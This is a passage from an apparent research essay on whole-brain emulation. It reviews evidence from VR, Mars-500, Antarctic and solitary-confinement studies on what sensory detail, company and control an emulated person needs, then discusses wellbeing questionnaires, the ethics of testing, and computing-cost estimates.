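Much of this had worn off by the next day. Hypki, Anvari and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Adaptation in VR*, repeated the training with ten people in nine sessions over two weeks. When participants put the headset back on and tried to walk straight without seeing a path, they usually drifted about a metre to the right over less than 6 metres, even after a weekend off. But their detection thresholds hadn't changed in tests on the fifth day of training and the day after training ended. The drift was also much smaller on those two days. The researchers suspect that the threshold test was responsible, because it exposed people to bends of many sizes in both directions.

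If they are right, engineers who can't avoid an error should at least keep it constant. An arm that was always 3 percent too long would probably soon feel normal, while one whose length varied from hour to hour might keep feeling wrong. People may also adapt to an error faster than repeated looks make it noticeable. Bölling's participants adapted within 150 walks, and 150 independent looks would raise a d′ of 0.1 only to 1.2. An emulated person would have even more reason to adapt, since they would never return to a world without the error. But adaptation can only help with errors that follow a rule, so it wouldn't help with a book whose words changed between readings.

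### How a person could find out

An emulated person could discover that their world is simulated by noticing a flaw, by testing it with instruments, or by remembering the scan.

Emulated people would usually realize from their memories that they were in a simulation before they noticed any flaw in it, and better rendering can't prevent that. Someone who agreed to a scan and then woke in an unfamiliar office would know what had happened. Someone scanned after death wouldn't remember the scan, but might remember arranging it, or being too ill to walk the day before.

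Instruments can reveal flaws far too small for the senses to detect. If gravity in the simulation were 1 percent too weak, which is more than it varies between the equator and the poles, few people would feel the difference, but a pendulum clock would lose about 18 seconds an hour. Written records also overcome the limits of memory. Someone who averages 900 recorded measurements of a desk combines the evidence from all of them, and an accurate ruler removes most of the error they have in common.

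In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), which the roadmap cites to support the view that a convincing environment needn't be physically exact, Bostrom considered how a simulator might cope with such tests. He suggested leaving out the microscopic structure of most things and filling it in only when someone was about to look. A person with an electron microscope usually can't check what they see against unobserved parts of the world. His main exception was a machine, such as a computer, that uses unseen microscopic processes to produce results that people can check.

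A trained scientist could check many other things. They could photograph the scratches on a coin under a microscope, leave the coin in a drawer for six months, and then compare it with the photograph, so the software would have to store every detail that anyone had seen. They could also measure the melting points of common chemicals and compare them with values they had memorized. Experiments with unknown results would be less of a problem, because the software would only need to keep the results consistent with each other. A virtual computer could pass its calculations to a real one, but a circuit the scientist built from separate parts would be harder to fake. In a world with the physics of a typical video game, snapping a pencil or looking at a drop of pond water through a magnifying glass might be enough to reveal the simulation.

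As a last resort, Bostrom's simulator could edit the brain of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or rewind a few seconds and rerun them differently. For an emulated person, editing would damage the mind the engineers were trying to keep intact. Deceiving a researcher who already remembered the scan would also have little point. If the person knows they are in a simulation, it only has to be good enough to live and work in, and hidden details, such as the inside of a pencil, can be left out until somebody exposes them.

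### Flaws that people notice and flaws that harm them

A flaw that people notice may do them no harm. Millions of people play games in which the water looks wrong and the characters walk through each other. Redirected walking provides more direct evidence. *Rethinking Redirected Walking* argues for bending paths beyond the detection threshold, and Coles, Hmaiti and LaViola describe three studies in which people accepted distortions they could detect. These people had chosen to be there and could leave, so their tolerance may not last for years.

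Other noticeable flaws do cause harm. Visible flicker at around 16 cycles a second can cause discomfort and even seizures, according to *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*. Strong redirection can make people feel sick, though the sickness may lessen with practice. In Bölling's experiment, scores on a sickness questionnaire rose by 13 points during the first day's session, but by only 5 and 8 points during the next two.

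A flaw that nobody notices can also be harmful. *Fluorescent lighting, headaches and eyestrain* (Wilkins, Nimmo-Smith and colleagues, 1989) compared ordinary office lights, which flickered 100 times a second, with lights that flickered thousands of times a second. The workers didn't know which kind they had, but headaches and eyestrain were less than half as common under the faster lights. An emulated person might also not realize that simulated lighting was causing their headaches.

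The table of thresholds has no row for signals from the heart, lungs or gut. The heartbeat-counting tasks showed that people are poor at noticing these signals even when they try, but Aspell and Heydrich's experiment with the flashing outline showed that the signals can still affect them. Detection thresholds are therefore a reasonable guide to how much detail a virtual office needs, but a poor guide to what a simulated body can do without. An engineer who removed signals one at a time until the person complained might remove the heartbeat and several hormones before the first complaint.

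## Long stays in confined or virtual surroundings

Nobody has lived in a virtual world for years, as an emulated person might. The closest evidence comes from people who spent days in headsets or spent months or years in cramped or monotonous real places.

### Days in a headset

In 2014 Steinicke and Bruder reported an experiment in which Steinicke spent 24 hours in virtual reality, where he worked, ate, slept and entertained himself. *Lingering effects associated with the consumer use of virtual reality* (2022) quotes their observation that he was confused several times about whether he was in the virtual or the real world, and mixed up objects and events from the two. Nordahl, Nilsson and colleagues, in *12 Hours in Virtual Reality*, checked two people every hour for 12 hours. The participants' symptoms were mild overall but rose about seven hours in.

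The longest controlled experiment lasted a working week. Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week*, had university staff do their own work for five eight-hour days in a headset and five at a desk with a similar screen and keyboard. Of the 18 people who started, two dropped out on their first day in the headset. One had a migraine, and the other felt anxious, sick and disoriented after about two hours. The other 16 gave these average ratings:

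| Measure | Headset week | Desk week |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 46.5 | 34.4 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Productivity (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Well-being (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Sickness questionnaire | 34.3 | 9.2 |

Anxiety and negative mood were also higher in the headset week, though positive mood was about the same. Eye strain was worse too, but it eased over the five days. In *Hold Tight*, Biener, Farzinnejad and colleagues (2024) analysed 559 hours of video from the experiment and found that people adjusted their headsets 46 percent less often by the last day.

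Much of this discomfort came from the hardware. Eleven of the 16 participants complained about comfort, mainly the headset's weight and pressure on the face, which an emulated person wouldn't have to bear. Other reactions had more to do with being in a virtual place. Nine people liked being cut off from distractions, but three found it a bit scary not to see who was near them. Everyone also went home each evening, so the experiment tested working in virtual surroundings but not living in them full-time.

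People who choose to work in headsets report a better experience. Biener, Winston and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild*, interviewed ten people who had used an Apple Vision Pro for at least six months, four of them for five to eight hours a day. Eight thought it made them more productive, and nine said they didn't feel isolated, but one got a headache within an hour. The sample also leaves out people who hated the device, since they would have stopped using it. These users could also see the real room through the headset whenever they wanted.

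Most longer continuous stays have been stunts. The Independent's *Man spends 48 hours immersed in virtual reality in artistic experiment* reports that the man had a panic attack after 25 hours but completed the 48 hours. The trade site DIGIT describes another man who spent a week in virtual reality and reported only brief dizziness afterwards. *Usage Matters* (February 2026) described the effects of multi-hour sessions and of use over several weeks as underexplored.

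### Why headsets make people sick

Cybersickness is a form of motion sickness caused by moving images, with symptoms that include nausea, dizziness, headache and eye strain. *Design guidelines for limiting and eliminating virtual reality-induced symptoms and effects* cites an estimate that at least a third of headset users get it, 5 percent of them severely.

The most widely accepted explanation of cybersickness is sensory conflict. When someone sitting in a chair uses a joystick to walk down a virtual corridor, their eyes signal movement but their inner ears signal that they are still. A picture that lags behind a turn of the head causes a similar conflict. *Preregistered test of whether a virtual nose reduces cybersickness* describes a theory that the brain mistakes the conflict for a sign of poisoning and tries to expel the poison. The paper adds that the conflict causes sickness only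 while it is new to the person.

Virtual reality sickness builds up during a session and lessens with repeated exposure. In *Just Roll with It* (2025), each extra minute in virtual reality raised the odds of a worse sickness score by 11 percent, so ten more minutes would nearly triple them. Repeated exposure cut the odds by 75 percent. Sickness can also affect thinking. In *Do Not Immerse and Drive?* (2025), Zielasko, Rehling and colleagues made people sick with a simulated carousel and followed them for 90 minutes afterwards. The participants' stress markers rose and their working memory got worse.

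Experiments on the inner ear support the conflict theory. *Reducing cybersickness in 360-degree virtual reality* (2021) reports that symptoms improve when researchers supply the missing balance signals, either by physically moving the person or by stimulating the inner ear electrically. *Motion sickness* reports that only people who have completely lost inner-ear function seem immune to motion sickness in nearly all conditions. In a rival theory, the cause is difficulty keeping one's posture steady. This theory also has experimental support, and it could explain some of the same findings because the inner ear helps with balance.

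In an emulation, the software could avoid the conflict between sight and balance by calculating each movement of the simulated head once and deriving both signals from it. The signals would then agree if they arrived on time, and walking down a virtual corridor should cause no more sickness than walking down a real one. A person reading in a virtual car might still feel carsick, because a faithful simulation would reproduce the ordinary conflict between the still page they see and the motion they feel.

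Leaving out the balance signal might also prevent sickness, but it would be a poor choice because the world feels unreal to many patients who have lost balance function in both ears.

### The 520-day Mars simulation

In Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars, six healthy men lived in a sealed 550-cubic-metre facility in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. They had intact bodies and senses, real food, exercise, work and one another's company, but no daylight, weather or visitors. For most of the mission, the organizers delayed messages to and from mission control.

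All six crew members finished the mission. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) tracked their movements with wrist sensors and tested their mood and alertness every week. On average, the crew seemed well. They slept 7.4 hours a day, and their average depression score was 2.2 out of 100. The score roughly doubled between the first and second halves of the mission but stayed very low.

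The averages conceal large differences between the men, whom Basner's team identified only by letters:

| Man | Sleep | Depressive symptoms | Tendency to give flattering answers (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Split between the night and daytime naps | None in any week | 81 |
| b | Drifted to a 25-hour day | None in any week | 69 |
| c | Undisturbed | None in any week | 56 |
| d | Undisturbed | Almost none | 56 |
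| e | Regular hours, but he rated the quality poor | In 93 percent of weeks | 25 |
| f | Worsening insomnia, 6.5 hours a day | Almost none | 81 |

Crew member f also reported high stress and had 64 percent of the crew's lapses on a reaction-time test. Only c and d showed neither disturbed behaviour nor distress, and the rest of the crew talked to these two the most.

Before the mission, the men had taken a test of how favourably people present themselves. Man e, the only one with frequent depressive symptoms, scored by far the lowest. Basner and colleagues therefore warn that others may have felt low without admitting it. The sleep and reaction-time results don't depend on honest answers, and they show that at least three of the men had changed.

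The crew moved less as the months passed, and they rated their workload lower after the first quarter of the mission. *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* reports that they took longer to fall asleep once the confinement started, and that this continued after it ended. *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* reports that scans showed changes in the white matter, the brain's wiring, near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes. The researchers thought that lack of space and stimulation had caused these changes.

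A shorter trial might have missed much of this. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* describes little change in stress or sleep among an earlier crew who spent 105 days in the same facility. But most of the Mars-500 men's individual problems appeared early and persisted, so a trial of a few months could still help identify people who would cope badly.

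### Antarctic winters and other habitats

Winter crews in Antarctica live for months in a small station with the same few companions and darkness outside. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* reports that after 14 months at the German station Neumayer III, the crew's dentate gyrus had shrunk by an average of 7.2 percent. The dentate gyrus is part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. Levels of a protein that supports neurons also fell, and the crew got worse at spatial tasks and selective attention.

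Scans of crews at another station, Concordia, showed losses of grey matter in the hippocampus and several other areas. The losses had partly reversed five months after the mission, and people who slept well lost less. Concordia stands at 3,230 metres, so thin air may have contributed. Batool, Jaswal and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal Volumetric Changes in Astronauts Following a Mission*, also found a smaller hippocampus in 17 astronauts after six months on the International Space Station, but weightlessness could be partly responsible.

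All of these groups could see, hear, touch and move, and their surroundings had all the physical detail that a convincing simulation is meant to reproduce. *COVID-19—The largest isolation study in history* attributes the changes at Neumayer III to a mixture of environmental deprivation, isolation and other stresses, and no study has separated their effects. An emulated brain has no tissue to shrink, but it could lose the same abilities if the model accurately reproduced how synapses and neurons respond to stress and monotony.

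Few newer habitat experiments approach the length of Mars-500. *Brains in space* reports that they usually last no more than about 60 days, with the SIRIUS projects at the same Moscow institute as an exception. It also notes that laboratory confinement lacks the danger and unpredictability of a real expedition. This could make the laboratory easier to bear, or duller.

### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement lose most of their contact with other people, often for weeks or months. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, reviewed 13 studies that compared prisoners who had been in solitary with prisoners who had not. The studies covered 382,440 prisoners, about 23 percent of whom had been in solitary. Five of the studies, with 4,517 people, had suitable measures of psychological symptoms. Symptoms were 0.45 standard deviations worse among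 those who had been in solitary, so about 62 percent of the time, a random prisoner from that group would have worse symptoms than a random prisoner from the other. Self-harm and death, especially by suicide, were also more common among prisoners who had been in solitary.

Prisons don't isolate people at random, so it is hard to establish what causes mental illness among isolated prisoners. Prisoners with mental illness may break more rules and so end up in solitary more often. *Association between Mental Illness and Disciplinary Confinement* (2024) examines both whether illness leads to isolation and whether isolation makes illness worse.

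One way to separate the two is to follow the same prisoners over time. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues did this for a year in Colorado and found that most prisoners in segregation did not get worse. Critics objected that some of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation, and that prisoners may hide their symptoms. The average harm is therefore uncertain, but the link with suicide is a strong reason for caution, because a few people can be in serious danger even when the average harm is mild.

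Prisoners in solitary confinement also lose more than company. *The Health Effects of Solitary Confinement*, by Shalev, describes small, bare cells with little natural light, little or no view outside and little to do, and guards who tightly control prisoners' movements. In Zubek's confinement experiment, going without visitors for a week added almost nothing to the harm, so loneliness may take longer than a week to do damage, or may do more when a person also has nothing to do and no control over the situation.

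### Variety, rhythm, company and control

These cases suggest that an emulated person needs several things that better graphics wouldn't provide, including variety. People became less active or lost abilities in places that were physically real but hardly changed. A pretty view may not be enough, since one of the Vision Pro users often worked in virtual landscapes at first, but the novelty wore off. New tasks, places and events would probably help more than sharper textures.

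Simulating a daily rhythm should take almost no computation. Two of the six Mars-500 men drifted away from normal hours even though the mission ran on a 24-hour clock. For a fifth of the mission, at least one of the two was asleep while the rest of the crew was awake, or awake while the rest slept. A simulated sun that rose and set would give an emulated person a cue that those men lacked.

Company is harder to provide, because people have to get along. The Mars-500 crew had trained together and reported only eight conflicts among themselves, compared with 41 with mission control. In an earlier Moscow experiment, which put together groups who didn't know each other, one man left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. Differences in speed could also make company harder to provide. If an emulated person ran ten times as fast as a living brain, an hour's wait for a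 living colleague's reply would feel like ten hours. They might need the company of other emulated people running at the same speed.

The need for control is more of an inference, based partly on the fact that headset volunteers could take the device off and the Mars-500 crew could quit, whereas prisoners can't leave. Basner and colleagues also suggest that giving a crew more say over its work might reduce conflict with mission control. An emulated person could at least be allowed to change rooms, contact people outside and pause the simulation.

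Crews may cope better than most emulated people would, because space agencies choose healthy volunteers and train them. Even so, four of the six Mars-500 men had some disturbance. Engineers could select people for scanning just as carefully, but the Mars-500 crew also knew when they would leave, and an emulated person might not. Guaranteeing emulated people a date on which they could stop work and decide what to do next would take no computing power. Other differences make the evidence look too pessimistic. Antarctic crews face real danger and cold, and many prisoners were unwell or frightened before they were isolated. An emulated person might also have dangers to worry about, however, such as being switched off.

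## Questionnaires and other measures for an emulated person

Nobody has designed a test of whether an emulated person is well. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain emulation lacks standard criteria even for judging a model's accuracy. They call for tests of embodied behaviour and of how a model responds to controlled disturbances, but leave out ethics and whether personality would survive. The closest measures come from virtual-reality laboratories and psychiatric clinics, and most are questionnaires.

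### Presence and embodiment

The Slater-Usoh-Steed questionnaire has six questions about presence, which people answer on a scale from 1 to 7. One is about how strongly they felt they were in the virtual place, and another about whether they remember it as images they saw or as somewhere they visited. Researchers often count the answers of 6 or 7, which gives a score from 0 to 6. The Igroup questionnaire has 14 items, covering the general sense of being there, the sense of space, involvement and how real the scene seemed. Neither questionnaire has a cut-off score for normal presence.

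In 2000 Usoh and colleagues had ten people search for a box in a real office and another ten do the same in a virtual copy. People should feel more present in the real office, but the average score on the Slater-Usoh-Steed questionnaire was only marginally higher there. A second presence questionnaire showed no significant difference. With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a high score from an emulated person would not show that a virtual office felt as real to them as the real one they remembered.

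The usual procedure doesn't suit an emulated person either. Schwind, Knierim and colleagues note in *Using Presence Questionnaires in Virtual Reality* that people typically rate their presence after leaving the virtual scene. An emulated person can't leave, and would struggle to say whether they felt they were in the virtual place or "elsewhere".

*Avatar Embodiment. A Standardized Questionnaire* (Peck and Gonzalez-Franco, 2021) presents a 16-statement measure of embodiment, reduced from 25 statements after an analysis of 443 completed forms from nine experiments. People rate each statement from 1 to 7. The statements form four overlapping groups (appearance, response, ownership and multi-sensory), and the final score is the average of the four group averages. Internal consistency, which measures how closely the answers within a group agree, was between 0.72 and 0.82 out of a maximum of 1.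 In one experiment, the average score was 3.4 for people with a virtual body and 2.1 for people without one.

This score could mislead engineers, because it rises when people feel that their body has changed. Suppose a simulated body feels exactly like the original. The person would give a 1 to the seven statements about leaving their body or being altered by the virtual one and a 7 to the other nine, for a total of only 4.6 out of 7. Four of the statements also mention a "real" body, which the person no longer has.

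Roth and Latoschik (2019) offer a better model in *Construction of a Validated Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire*, because they score ownership, agency and change in the body separately. Engineers would hope for high scores on ownership and agency and a low score on change. But these ratings may be hard to compare with ones from before the scan. Macquarie University's *Tools to enhance VR tech use in practical application* reports that work on a newer 11-item questionnaire found that embodiment in an avatar doesn't correspond directly to embodiment in one's physical body.

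### Depersonalization and dissociation

*The Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale* (Sierra and Berrios, 1996) lists 29 strange experiences, such as suddenly feeling unreal or cut off from the world. People rate how often they have had each one in the past six months and how long it lasts. The ratings sum to a total between 0 and 290. *The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale* (2000) reports an internal consistency of 0.89 and finds that scores separated 35 patients with depersonalization disorder from patients with anxiety or epilepsy.

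The original cut-off on the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale (CDS) is 70. It correctly identifies 75.7 percent of people with depersonalization and 87.2 percent of those without it, according to *Italian (cross cultural) adaptation and validation of the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale (CDS)* (Migliorini, Dell'Erba and colleagues, 2012). But the best cut-off for the 92 patients in that study was 59. *Adaptación y validación al castellano de la Escala de Despersonalización de Cambridge* (Molina Castillo, Martínez de la Iglesia and colleagues, 2006) found that the best cut-off was 58.5 for patients with schizophrenia and 86 for patients with depression.

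What a high score means also depends on how common the condition is. If 2 percent of emulated people had it, 11 percent of those scoring above 70 would be true cases, compared with 86 percent if half of all emulated people had it. Nobody knows whether the actual rate is closer to 2 percent or 50 percent.

A high score may also reflect depression. Among Molina Castillo's 130 patients, scores correlated slightly more strongly with a depression questionnaire (0.68) than with another measure of depersonalization (0.65). An emulated person should therefore take a depression questionnaire as well.

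Six months is too long a period for monitoring someone whose body is changing. *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* shortened it to one month. *Predictors of Poor Mental Health Outcomes in Healthcare Workers during COVID-19* used a two-question version covering two weeks, with a cut-off of 3 out of 6.

The Dissociative Experiences Scale is broader, covering memory gaps and daydreaming as well as detachment. People mark how often they have each of 28 experiences, from 0 to 100 percent of the time, and the score is the average. *An Update on the Dissociative Experiences Scale* (Carlson and Putnam, 1993) reports averages between about 4 and 8 in samples of ordinary adults and suggests a cut-off of 30 for severe dissociation. Retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, ranged from 0.79 to 0.96.

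Carlson and Putnam designed the Dissociative Experiences Scale to measure a lasting trait, and they warn that small differences between healthy people may mean nothing. They also describe a reanalysis that found the scale reliably measures only general dissociation, so its questions about depersonalization may not work as a separate test. The scale would be more useful for screening people before a scan than for monitoring them weekly afterwards.

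### Sensing the inside of the body

A widely used questionnaire on interoception is *The Multidimensional Assessment of Interoceptive Awareness, Version 2 (MAIA-2)* (Mehling, Acree and colleagues, 2018). People rate 37 statements from 0 (never) to 5 (always), and researchers calculate eight averages, for qualities such as noticing sensations and trusting the body. It has no established cut-off for illness. *Applying an osteopathic intervention to improve mild to moderate mental health symptoms* gives the internal consistency of the eight scales as 0.64 to 0.83. If engineers removed an emulated person's simulated breath, the person would honestly stop reporting that they notice changes in their breathing. The lower score would reflect the change to the simulated body and wouldn't show whether the person was worse off.

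Mehling and colleagues acknowledge that such reports don't clearly match how accurately people sense their bodies. Heartbeat counting, the most common test of that accuracy, also has serious problems. *Interoceptive Accuracy Scores from the Heartbeat Counting Task are Problematic* found a correlation of only 0.16 between counted and actual heartbeats. In *Contribution of time estimation and knowledge to heartbeat counting task performance*, Desmedt, Corneille and colleagues (2020) found that people partly estimate the answer from the time elapsed and what they know about heart rates. An emulated person who felt nothing, but guessed 70 beats a minute when the simulated heart was beating at 60, would score 0.83, higher than the average of 0.71 among Michal's healthy volunteers.

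Judging whether tones match one's heartbeat is a better test, but Murphy (2023), in *Interoception*, points out that about 70 percent of people fail the best tests of this kind, so failing would be normal. *Operationalizing the Mind–Body Connection* describes a review of 13 newer tasks, all of which were variations on estimating heart rate or judging timing. Murphy suggests counting the situations in which a person notices their heartbeat, such as after hard exercise. This would work well in an emulation, because engineers could set the strength of the heartbeat signal and find the level at which the person felt it. In a living person, researchers can rarely tell a weak signal from poor perception.

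### Behaviour and bodily reactions

Bodily reactions are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but they are useful only if the brain model causes them. If the body simulation automatically produced sweat whenever a knife appeared, the sweat would not be evidence of fear.

| Measure | What it could show in an emulated person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in felt hand position | Whether seeing the hand in the wrong place shifts where the person feels it | The average effect in Lush's students was about half a centimetre |
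| Flinching from a threat | Whether the brain model tries to protect the simulated body | The person may have learned that nothing there can injure them |
| Skin response | Whether the brain model sends the signals that cause sweating | Excitement and effort cause sweating too |
| Heart rate | Whether the brain model speeds up the heart in a fright | Meaningless if the heart follows a script |

Engineers wouldn't need simulated skin to measure a skin response, since they could read the nerve signals that would have made the skin sweat. They could also measure the brain's reaction directly. Peck and Gonzalez-Franco cite an experiment in which one brain response was stronger when a person's avatar was under threat, and was related to how embodied the person reported feeling. But Michal's depersonalized patients showed that people can react normally without feeling normal.

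### Norms and motives

All the published averages come from people with living bodies. An emulated person might score unusually high on the Cambridge scale because they are ill, or because some of its statements describe their situation accurately. This is another reason to compare each person with their own earlier scores.

Emulated people may also have reasons to give false answers. Someone who fears that engineers will pause or alter them if they seem unwell could hide their symptoms, as some of the Mars-500 crew may have done. Someone who wants a better body or less work could exaggerate theirs. To encourage honest answers, an independent clinician could collect them, and the engineers could promise that no answer would lead to deletion. Friends from before the scan could judge whether the person still seemed like themselves, which none of these questionnaires measures.

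### How large a change has to be

Scores vary even when people don't change. Suppose a questionnaire has a standard deviation of 10 points and a retest reliability of 0.9. The typical error in one score is

error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.1 = 3.2 points

Each score has a typical error of 3.2 points, so the difference between two scores has a typical error of 3.2 × √2, or 4.5 points. Chance alone would produce a difference of more than 8.8 points (1.96 × 4.5) only 5 percent of the time. A rise of 9 points is just above that threshold.

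*Zoomed out* reports a standard deviation of 35.9 for the Cambridge scale in an online sample, and Migliorini's team found a retest reliability of 0.94. With those figures, a person's score would have to rise by about 25 points to count as a real change. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation and the reliability come from different groups. Someone who started at 41, the median in the online sample, could get reliably worse and still score below the cut-off of 70. Reliability could well be lower than 0.94, since in Molina Castillo's study 21 patients retook the test within ten days and often ended up on the other side of the cut-off. If it were 0.8, the score would have to rise by 45 points.

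Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If someone took five questionnaires on ten occasions, and each result had an independent 2.5 percent chance of being a false rise, there would be a 72 percent chance of at least one false rise. A second test could confirm any rise before anyone acted on it. Testing the person several times before the scan would also help. If the baseline were the average of four scores, the 8.8 points in the first example would fall to 6.9.

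### Recording, repetition and copies

Engineers could record every spike in the emulated brain, but they would have nothing equally detailed from before the scan to compare it with. They could instead calculate what electrodes on the scalp would pick up and compare that with an EEG recorded before the scan. A slower alpha rhythm, like that of Zubek's volunteers, would be a warning sign that didn't depend on honest answers, though a normal EEG wouldn't prove that the person was content.

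Engineers could also save an emulation's state and run the same hour again. An identical rerun would give identical answers, errors included, so the engineers would have to vary something, such as the random noise in the model. They could then measure how much a score varies in a person who doesn't remember taking the test before, which researchers can't do with living people.

The most powerful method would be to start several copies from the same saved state and give them different bodies. If the copies with a heartbeat stayed well and those without one became depersonalized, differences in personality or history couldn't explain it. But copies would come to differ even in identical bodies, so one copy per body wouldn't be enough. In the example above, the error in comparing one copy with another is at least 4.5 points. With four copies in each body, the error in comparing the two averages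 could fall to 2.2 points. However many copies were used, the results would show only how this one person reacts.

### The ethics of testing

The more precise result in that example requires eight people instead of two, and the experiment may make half of them ill. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes a "principle of assuming the most", which means treating an emulation as if it could have any mental property of the original. By that principle, a distressed copy counts as a person in distress, even if the engineers doubt that it is conscious. Sandberg also suggests that emulations could have perfect painkillers, because software can block the activity that causes pain. But blocking low mood or detachment during a trial would hide the harm the trial was meant to detect.

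Consent is also difficult. A copy would remember agreeing to the experiment before the scan, but the person who agreed may have expected to be in the comfortable group, so each copy should be able to refuse after waking. A volunteer can leave an ordinary trial and go home, but a copy needs somewhere to live and a guarantee that nobody will delete it once the data are collected. Restoring an unhappy copy to an earlier saved state wouldn't undo the distress, and the person would lose everything they had experienced since.

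These drawbacks are a strong reason to begin with one emulated person who tries different conditions in turn. The evidence would be weaker, because the effects of one condition might carry over into the next, but nobody would have to create people in order to make them worse off.

### A proposed test plan

The following plan is a proposal, and nobody has tried it. All periods are in experienced time.

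1. Before the scan, test the person at least four times over several months. Include the two-week depersonalization questions, a depression questionnaire, open-ended thinking tasks, brain waves, and skin and heart reactions. Ask close friends to describe the person's character and values. Agree on the stopping rules with the person.
2. Start the emulation with the fullest body and environment available, including a responsive heart, breath, balance and hormones. Change nothing until the scores have been steady for at least two months. This wait helps to separate the shock of waking up as an emulation from the effects of a poor body.
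3. Reduce one channel at a time, in small steps of about four weeks, and restore it fully before reducing another. Begin with visual detail away from the centre of gaze. Leave balance, heartbeat and hormones until last, if anyone reduces them at all, because a person might not recognize what was making them unwell.
4. Include some periods in which nothing changes, without telling the person which they are. The person should have agreed to this in advance. If they feel worse in these periods too, expectation may be the cause.
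5. Restore the channel immediately if the person asks, without requiring a reason. Do the same if they become confused, believe in a hallucination or think about suicide, or if a second test confirms a reliable rise in depersonalization or depression.
6. End the trial if the person hasn't recovered within two weeks of getting the channel back.
7. Test combinations only after each reduction has proved harmless by itself, and keep testing for years afterwards, since four good weeks can't show that a body is safe to live in.

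## Cost estimates for giving emulated researchers a minimal interface

The test plan starts with the fullest body available, but whoever pays for the computers may prefer to give an emulated researcher little more than text, a screen and a roughly simulated body. The computing power saved could run more researchers, or run each one faster.

### Who has suggested it

The nearest thing to a proposal for a minimal interface is the economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson expected an emulated person with no connection to the world to go crazy or attempt suicide, but he thought that "very crude fingers and eyes or ears" might be enough to make life worth living and to make the person productive at mathematics or writing novels. He expected better bodies or virtual reality to open up most other trades and make people miss their original bodies much less. Hanson saw crude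 senses as a starting point for early emulations, not as a way to save money, and he gave no psychological evidence that they would be enough.

In an online discussion in 1998, Hanson warned that people easily underestimate the cost of simulating a vivid, shared, natural-looking world. But his later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), describes emulated people who work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in very comfortable, beautiful virtual surroundings, even though they earn at most a few times what their hardware costs.

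Others want emulated workers for their speed and numbers. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulated worker's state at a moment of peak productivity, then starting a copy from that state for each short task and deleting it afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, presents joint work with Shulman on using emulations for AI safety. If the leader in an arms race were four years ahead and its emulated researchers ran 1,000 times faster than living people, they would have 4,000 years of their own time to design safety measures. Neither Shulman nor Salamon discusses what body or surroundings these workers would have. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan to create emulations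 before 2040, also presents them as a way to run safety researchers faster.

Hanson's book assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. As of 2026, that looks unlikely because AI systems already do a growing share of research and nobody has emulated even a mouse.

### The body's share of the computing

Suppose a convincing body and world take 500 TFLOPS (5 × 10^14 FLOPS), which fits the roadmap's "several hundred" and leaves some room for muscles. Whether that is a lot depends on the brain model, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for the brain range over a factor of ten million. They estimate 10^15 FLOPS for a model that treats groups of about 1,000 neurons as single units, 10^18 for one with individual spiking neurons, and 10^22 for one that also tracks the electrical state of each part of every neuron.

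Removing the simulated body and world would save a large share of the computation only with the 10^15 model, where they add 50 percent to what the brain needs. The same computers could then run three people instead of two. The body and world add 0.05 percent with the 10^18 model and practically nothing with the 10^22 model.

The saving is worthwhile only if people work nearly as well without a proper body. With the 10^15 model, an employer would benefit as long as each person stayed at least two-thirds as productive. With the 10^18 model, each person would have to stay 99.95 percent as productive, so losing 15 seconds of an eight-hour day would cancel the gain. It's also doubtful that the 10^15 model could emulate a particular person, since it has no individual neurons or synapses to store that person's memories.

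Engineers could also make the body and world take less computing without removing any senses. An illustrative split of the 500 TFLOPS is 300 for vision, 100 for the sound in a room and 100 for muscles. Drawing fine detail only where the person is looking might cut vision 14-fold, to about 21 TFLOPS. Ten people in the same room could share the calculation of its sound, at 10 TFLOPS each. Modelling muscles as simple lines would take almost no computing. The total would then be about 31 TFLOPS per person, plus touch, for which there is no estimate.

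| Brain model | Brain (FLOPS) | Added by a 500-TFLOPS body and world | Added by a 31-TFLOPS one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50% | 3% |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| Detailed electrical state | 10^22 | 0.000005% | 0.0000003% |

More efficient brain models would raise the share again. An event-driven model skips ahead to the next spike and updates only what that spike affects, whereas the usual method updates the whole model at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to make little difference in a densely connected brain. In their example, a neuron updated every tenth of a millisecond needs 10,000 updates a second, but it also receives about 10,000 spikes a second, so an event-driven model would update it about as often.

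A simulated body and world would add very little to the computing an emulated brain needs, even if the brain model updated synapses only when spikes arrived. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* describes a spiking model with 10^15 synapses, each needing 10 operations 1,000 times a second. That comes to 10^19 FLOPS, ten times the figure in the roadmap's table. If each synapse instead needed 100 operations only when a spike arrived, about once a second, the total would be 10^17 FLOPS. A 500-TFLOPS body and world would then add 0.5 percent.

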